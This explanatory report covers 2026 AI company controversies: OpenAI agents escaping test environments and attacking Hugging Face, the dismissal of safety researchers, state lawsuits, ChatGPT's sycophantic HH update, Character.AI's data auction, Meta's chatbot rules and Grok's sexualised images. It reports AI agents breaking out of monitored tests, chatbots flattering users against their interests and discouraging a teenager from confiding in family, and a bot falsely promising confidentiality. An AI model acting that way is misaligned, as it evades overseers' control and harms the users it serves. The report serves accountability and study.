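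Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company acknowledged in August that it had seen models getting out of their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several such warning signs that OpenAI either missed or did not act on.

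Most of the safeguards described so far apply when a company decides whether to release a model. They couldn't have helped here, because the harm came before there was anything to release. Constantin notes that Europe's AI rules may not cover the model either.

OpenAI did make some concessions afterwards. It let two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report. It also promised better-isolated tests and more computing power for monitoring. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote that by late October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place, and complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to their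 earlier questions had left out the two employees' warnings.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal, the week before, of three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped run a programme that sets out the evidence for a model's safety. Their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, published by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their posts quoted by NPR give this account:

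| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave details or put the reason in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

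OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo that OpenAI also gave to NPR, the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

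Disappearing messages could mean that the three were hiding something from their employer, or they could be an ordinary habit of people who work on security. An outsider can't tell which without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former staff, but it has given too few for anyone to check its account. The researchers' account is more specific but just as self-interested. OpenAI admits that it dismissed them, but the claim that it did so to protect what Balesni called its near-term corporate interests remains an allegation.

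If the remaining staff believe OpenAI dismissed Korbak for his frequent contact with METR, they will probably be more careful about what they tell METR, even if the company had a sound reason to dismiss him. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would take very little effort and remove most of the guesswork about what is allowed. They also asked it to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Outsiders will be able to check whether it does.

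Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The two employees' e-mails are an exception, since they reached the public through a newspaper. But Nolan's conclusion is generally right, and it becomes more accurate as a company allows fewer people to talk to outsiders.

### What the law protects

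California gives AI staff the most specific protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish an employee for reporting a serious danger, but it has several limits:

- The employee's job must include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and most product staff don't qualify.
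- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

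An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

The two employees who e-mailed executives used a route the act recognises, if their jobs and the danger they described met the other conditions. Korbak's position is weaker for his talks with METR, because private research groups, like journalists, aren't on the act's list. He would have to argue that OpenAI punished him for something he had also raised internally.

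Other laws fill some of the gaps. An older California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a manager, however small the danger. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Those companies now include Anthropic, but OpenAI is still private. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they allow people to go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law for American AI workers in May 2025. In October 2026, twenty members of Congress were still asking Altman for a personal promise, which suggests they expected little from existing law.

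Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, draws on experience helping AI whistleblowers and sees the dismissals as a warning against self-policing. Legal protection, however well drafted, can compensate someone who loses a job, but it can't make an executive act on that person's warning.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it on 16 November 2026. He sued under two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, rather than under the memorandum by which his office had accepted OpenAI's conversion a year earlier. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the foundation that controls it.

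The state blames the break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety." The complaint's main charge about oversight is that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing them, and then failed to monitor them closely. OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face contacted it days later.

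The deception charge depends on what OpenAI told people. According to the state, the company repeatedly assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant watch, while it was breaking its own internal policies. If the state can prove this, its case will be stronger than one about bad security alone, because customers and neighbours can at least take precautions when a company admits its tests are risky. The state also raises the externality problem, arguing that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to defend themselves against an AI company's experiments.

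California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by sending mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is striking, but its significance depends on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control, which could range from a trivial breach of instructions to an attack on a stranger's computer. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the list of incidents.

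Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the conduct. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

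Pusateri told Boone that the state appeared to be singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. His claim about the other laboratories is largely true. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models got out of tests and attacked other organisations' computers. In September, Representative Greg Casar criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic for not being open enough about their incidents, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

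The reply is a weak defence for OpenAI, though. American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, tugboat owners were held liable for barges lost in a storm that a radio would have warned them about, even though most tugs carried no radio. The reply also doesn't answer the charge about misleading assurances, since other companies' accidents don't affect whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

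### The non-profits' suit against five companies

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a case by four non-profit groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups draw the opposite conclusion from the argument about a shared problem, reasoning that if no company can control these systems, a court should stop all of them.

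Critics take much of their evidence from the companies' own leaders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. It also cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly, and similar warnings from Musk, Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg. These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger but much weaker evidence of greed, because someone who believed that a careful company had to keep competing would have said the same things.

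As private parties, the groups must show that they lost money or property to sue under the unfair-competition law, which California's attorney general need not do. They are also asking for much more than California is. A judge can order one company to monitor its tests properly and check whether it has obeyed, but an order to stop developing advanced AI would require the court to decide what counts as advanced and to supervise five of the richest companies in the world. The suit also gives little reason why the company with the fewest incidents should face the same order as the one with the most.

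### Was it the money?

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the critic Marcus (2026) thinks the record clearly shows that a greedy company is to blame. He compares the case with the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Jurors in the Pinto litigation saw evidence that Ford had known of cheap ways to make the tank safer and had sold the car without them.

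The executives' reply to the two employees is the closest parallel to the Ford case in OpenAI's record. They were answering a specific warning internally, and they gave the release schedule as their reason for going ahead. That is far better evidence of motive than OpenAI's general need for revenue. But the comparison is incomplete, because the public doesn't know what the employees asked for, what it would have cost, or whether it would have prevented the break-in. Nor has anyone reported why staff let the evaluation run in late May. They may have been hurrying to meet a deadline or may have misjudged what they saw.

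OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That makes it harder to argue that nobody could have caught the problem with the technology of the time. The result isn't conclusive, because engineers who know what an incident looked like can build a monitor to recognise it. Such a monitor would also have been of little use in July if it raised hundreds of false alarms a day.

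The incidents at other companies make it harder to blame greed. Alphabet and Meta are very profitable and could easily have afforded slower tests, yet their models got out too. This suggests a technical problem that the whole industry underestimated. But competition could also explain it, since a rich company can fear falling behind as much as a poor one. In 杨's summary, OpenAI had the most incidents classed as worrying. Its greater need for money could explain this, but so could a more thorough search of its records.

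Commercial pressure can lead to poor engineering. Engineers with a fixed date skip checks they would otherwise have made, and the result looks like incompetence. The release schedule probably contributed to weak monitoring at OpenAI, but the evidence so far doesn't prove that it caused this break-in. A victory for California might not settle whether it did, because the state can win under the unfair-competition law without proving why OpenAI acted as it did. The lawsuit could still help by forcing OpenAI to hand over its records, especially those from late May that show who chose to keep the evaluation running and what reason they gave.

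## Training chatbots to keep users coming back

Commercial pressure also affects how chatbots talk to people. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). Sycophancy means flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests. But OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on what users like and judges its success partly by how often and how long people use it. In April 2025 the company released a version that test users liked and came back to, then had to withdraw it within days because it flattered people so heavily.

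### How users' approval shapes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text, and train it to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, software scores the answer, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. If flattering answers score higher on average, the model learns to give more of them, even if nobody asks for flattery.

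Much depends on how heavily each signal counts. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the score has only two parts, the quality of the answer and the user's approval. With invented figures, the result could look like this:

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Score if approval counts for 20% | Score if approval counts for 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
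| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The answers are the same in both cases, but at 20% the training favours honesty and at 40% it favours flattery.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on the new version, and experienced staff talk to it. If it looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. Flattery does well in these tests too, because people rate an answer soon after they read it, while someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may need months to find out whether the advice was good. An A/B test is a poor check on this kind of training because both depend on what users like at the time.

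Georgetown Law's brief describes research that supports this explanation. In 2023 Anthropic used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption, to test systems that predict which answers people will prefer. These systems often rated a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception above an accurate one. Any company that trains on human approval, not just OpenAI, therefore has to correct for this problem.

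OpenAI came to pay more attention to engagement over time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI's decision to hire an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

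A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company watches this figure because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is partly right, since people do return to tools that work, but the figure counts a student who gets good help with chemistry the same as a lonely person who can't stop talking to the chatbot.

Heavy use adds to OpenAI's computing costs, but people who come back every day are more likely to pay for a subscription, and more recently OpenAI can also show them advertisements.

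### The update called HH

For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, engineers made many versions and had real users try the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too extravagantly. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched HH anyway and completed the rollout on 25 April.

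Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In a more worrying case cited in Georgetown Law's brief, a user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't normally see, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

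The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Some of this story comes from OpenAI and some only from its employees:

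| Point | Admitted by OpenAI | Reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A new signal from users' ratings helped weaken the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | Staff gave too much weight to conversations that users liked |
| A/B test | The few users who tried the update seemed to like it | They were also more likely to return daily |
| Warning | Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off | The team responsible for tone objected to the excessive praise |
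| Launch | The company relied on users' positive signals, which was "the wrong call" | Performance figures outweighed the team's judgment |
| Replacement | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, which was also too flattering |

The accounts differ most on what OpenAI knew. The company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The employees say staff had identified the problem and were discussing it by name. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the people who approved the launch knew about it, they overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

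The first two of the four questions used to judge such decisions are easy to answer, because OpenAI had told the public that its models shouldn't be sycophantic and accepts that this one was. The evidence of a commercial motive is good but incomplete. Managers gave more weight to figures that included a measure of commercial success than to the judgment of their own specialists. However, nobody has published a message in which a manager weighed flattery against revenue, and someone who trusted users to know what was good for them could have made the same decision.

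OpenAI also admits that the tests a new version had to pass did not include one for sycophancy. That is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had warned colleagues about emotionally vulnerable users as early as 2020, after finding that an earlier model sometimes gave such users disturbing guidance.

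After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. This promise is much more useful than a general instruction not to flatter, because it covers the situation in which the company had failed. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, because they don't see what testers say before a launch. Three months later, Georgetown Law's brief noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

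### The evidence of harm

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The chatbot had told one person that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and another that he was living in a computer simulation.

One of the people who died after conversations with ChatGPT was Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot occasionally suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The company has denied causing his death but acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. He died about two weeks before HH launched, so that update can't have contributed, but he was using GPT-4o when OpenAI introduced GG.

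If safeguards work worst in long conversations, as the company admitted, a chatbot trained to keep people talking will expose more users to its weakest protection.

OpenAI began studying its users' emotional wellbeing in 2024 with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT daily. The researchers found that a humanlike voice made no difference to how attached people became. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

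In August 2025, after introducing a new model, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

None of these figures measures how many crises ChatGPT caused. Reporters searched for the 50 cases and probably missed others, but some of these people might have fallen ill without a chatbot. The studies don't establish whether heavy use makes people lonely, lonely people use ChatGPT more, or both, because researchers didn't assign participants to heavy or light use. OpenAI's estimate counts people who showed signs of illness, whatever the cause, and covers users of the newer model rather than HH or GG. It could also be too low. Mental-health professionals told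 the New York Times that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, though that range measures how many people are vulnerable, not how many a chatbot has harmed.

OpenAI is in a much better position to find out because it can run A/B tests, which assign versions to users at random. If one group shows clearly more distress than the other, the version is the likely cause. But serious harm is rare, so a test large enough to show that people like a new version can still be too small to show that it makes some of them ill. Suppose 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania and a new version doubles that share. With 10,000 users in each group, OpenAI would expect about 7 cases in one and 14 in the other, which could well be chance. With a million in each group, it would expect about 700 and 1,400, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

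In early 2025 the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### A safer model and a "Code Orange"

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, agreed with users less readily and pushed back against delusional ideas. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford laboratory helped compare the two models, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI says it has since reduced this weakness. The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, but the model still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

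OpenAI deserves credit for releasing GPT-5, which flattered people less, especially since some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley sent all employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set several goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

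If the employees' account is accurate, a senior manager had acknowledged inside the company that a safer chatbot was less popular. This is better evidence of a conflict between safety and growth than anything reported about HH. It doesn't show that OpenAI gave up safety to meet the target, because staff could have attracted more users in other ways, such as with new features, and nobody has reported that they undid GPT-5's improvements. The danger depends partly on the memo's other goals. If staff also had to keep signs of distress below a fixed level, they could pursue growth within that limit. Without such a limit, they would be tempted to make the chatbot more flattering, since HH's results suggested that this would bring people back.

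The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and so could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers can now choose ChatGPT's personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". This respects the wishes of adults who want a warmer chatbot, and most of them probably won't be harmed. But people who are lonely or prone to delusions may be especially likely to choose the warmest option.

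The tests of GPT-5 date from 2025, and OpenAI has released several models since, so the tests don't measure how much its 2026 models flatter people. Obvious flattery, such as praise for a soggy cereal café, is probably easier to remove than the subtle kind. Few users will notice if a chatbot leaves out the best objection to their plan. Experts cited in Georgetown Law's brief warned that later models might become better at flattery that is hard to detect.

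The newer evidence mostly concerns protections for children rather than sycophancy itself. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for families, said some safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, introduced that August, did not work as intended. OpenAI's own records could contain much more evidence. *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that 42 state attorneys general, led by New York's, subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for documents on subjects including sycophancy and its strategies for retaining users.

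### The states' lawsuits

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI makes money from flattery. It argues that agreeable answers keep people talking, which gives the company more training data, leads users to buy more expensive subscriptions and raises the company's market value.

One of its main examples is Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. According to the complaint, the chatbot told him he would need the paid version to develop his theory, and he upgraded immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

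Florida goes too far when it says that OpenAI designed this behaviour to manipulate people. OpenAI says that the flattery in HH was an unintended result of training on users' approval. That explanation fits the known facts better, and the company withdrew the update when the problem became obvious. The state has a better case if it argues only that OpenAI had reason to know about the risk and released the product anyway while assuring the public that it was safe.

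Florida relies mainly on its consumer-protection law, which forbids two kinds of conduct that matter here:

- A deceptive practice is a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment. Florida points to OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe and adequately tested.
- An unfair practice can be one that causes substantial injury which consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. Florida points to features that encourage compulsive use and to the chatbot's imitation of human feelings.

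The deception charge is probably easier to prove, because the state can focus on what OpenAI said and knew and does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's illness or death. The unfairness charge depends more on how much injury ChatGPT causes, and the evidence of that is weak. OpenAI can also point to the hundreds of millions of people who find ChatGPT useful. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times the maximum under the California law that OpenAI also faces. A violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so a warning from its own testers could be important evidence.

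The case has moved slowly. A federal judge returned it to Florida's state courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are better understood as one argument than as eight independent assessments. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also cite the models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company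 manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent. The states made similar arguments against Meta, which in August agreed to a large settlement over teenagers' use of social media.

Attorneys general from both parties share this concern. Seven of the eight who sued are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona's is a Democrat, as is New York's, who leads the wider investigation. Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, reports that Oregon filed its own case in November.

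OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It mentioned parental controls, reminders to take breaks and special protections for younger users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before the August release of ChatGPT for Teens. If the new protections work, the states need a court order to change the product less, but the improvements don't affect whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

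OpenAI has also made a legal argument that would be of limited use against the states. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, so it can't be a defective one. That could defeat a product-liability claim, but Florida's consumer-protection law covers services as well as goods.

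OpenAI also says it wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This has some merit, because if a court made only ChatGPT less flattering, some users would probably switch to a chatbot that still flattered them. But the states are enforcing general laws against misleading consumers, which already apply to OpenAI's competitors.

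## Companion chatbots, children and sexual images

Companion chatbots sell a relationship, playing a friend, therapist or lover for as long as the user likes. In most other chatbots, flattery only prolongs the use of a tool that people opened for another purpose. Selling a relationship can be profitable because the product is hard to replace. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets can switch to a rival in an afternoon, but someone who has confided in one character for a year would have to leave that character behind. Many people also want sexual content, which most large AI companies refuse to supply, so a company that allows it can win users without a better model.

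The people harmed often didn't choose the product or pay for it. A child may pick the app but can't be expected to judge how months of romantic conversation with software will affect them. A woman whose photograph is altered by a stranger isn't a user of the product.

In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had tried a companion chatbot and about half used one regularly.

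### Character.AI

Character.AI let people create characters and talk to them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes how Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in 2024 after a breakdown closely linked to his romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. According to Harrison Dupré's later report on the company's auction, the founders had spoken openly about letting users decide what the service was for and about the close bonds many users formed with the characters. The founders therefore knew that users were becoming attached, but they may not have known that this was dangerous.

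In November 2025, a year after the first suit, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It settled the families' cases in early 2026 for undisclosed sums. The claim that the chatbots caused these deaths remains an allegation, because the settlements did not establish it.

The company was popular but never profitable, because it spent more on computing and legal fees than it earned. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Some people had already profited from it by then, because Google had paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and had hired its founders in 2024, two months before the first lawsuit.

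Bankruptcy created a new conflict between money and promises, because Character.AI had to raise what it could for its creditors, and its users' conversations were among the things it could sell. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included location data and risk scores, from which a buyer could have learned which users the company had flagged.

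California's attorney general says Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts that a chatbot posing as a therapist went further when consumer groups tested it, telling the tester that anything they shared "stays just between you and me." A frightened teenager would have had no reason to distinguish this improvised line from company policy.

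Character.AI's draft sale contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for protecting user data, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash under terms that put no limits on its use of the data. Character.AI tried to keep the identity of the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge insisted on disclosure.

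The same bidder won the auction in December with an offer of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The terms had improved by then. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It described the deal as the sale of a working service rather than of data, and said that adult users would keep their characters and chat histories. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

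The states had asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors, whatever their age now, but the exclusion has a gap. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 may have an adult account, and so may a child who lied about their age.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, with rules for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited more explicit talk. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages allowing such conversations were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

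The rule appears to have been deliberate. The document classed some romance with a child as acceptable and some as unacceptable, and Reuters found that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. Internal messages made public in a New Mexico court case in January 2026 indicate that safety staff had objected to romantic companions. Meta said the state was quoting selectively. That month, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

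The evidence of motive is second-hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had pressed staff to loosen the chatbots' limits, telling them he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and wouldn't miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the report is right, he feared losing a new market to rivals, a commercial motive even at a company as profitable as Meta. Nobody has published a count of the children who had such conversations, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

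### Grok's images of real people

xAI had treated sexual content as a selling point since August 2025, when it gave Grok a "Spicy" mode. The Verge reported that month that the mode had produced undressed images of Taylor Swift without being asked to, so the company had nearly five months' warning. In late December, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Interest exploded on 31 December after Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

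Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, took a random sample. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud studied an earlier period for the non-profit AI Forensics.

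| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

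The first two totals differ mainly because the Center also counted men and children, and classed any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear as sexual. The lower figure is safer to quote. Neither total is the number of victims, because some people altered pictures of themselves and others had many pictures made of them.

The Center's estimate for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The number is a central estimate, and the Center's definition is wider than the legal one. All the counts leave out images people made privately. Indicator reports that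 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

On 8 January X responded to abuse of the image tool on its network by limiting it to paying users. This helped somewhat, since the number of images fell significantly and payment makes users easier to trace. But subscribers could still use the tool to undress strangers, as Futurism pointed out, and the harm to the women pictured was the same. Grok's website also still let users do this for free.

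About a week later, X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing, and repeated its "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. The app and website still allowed sexual images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit images on Grok.

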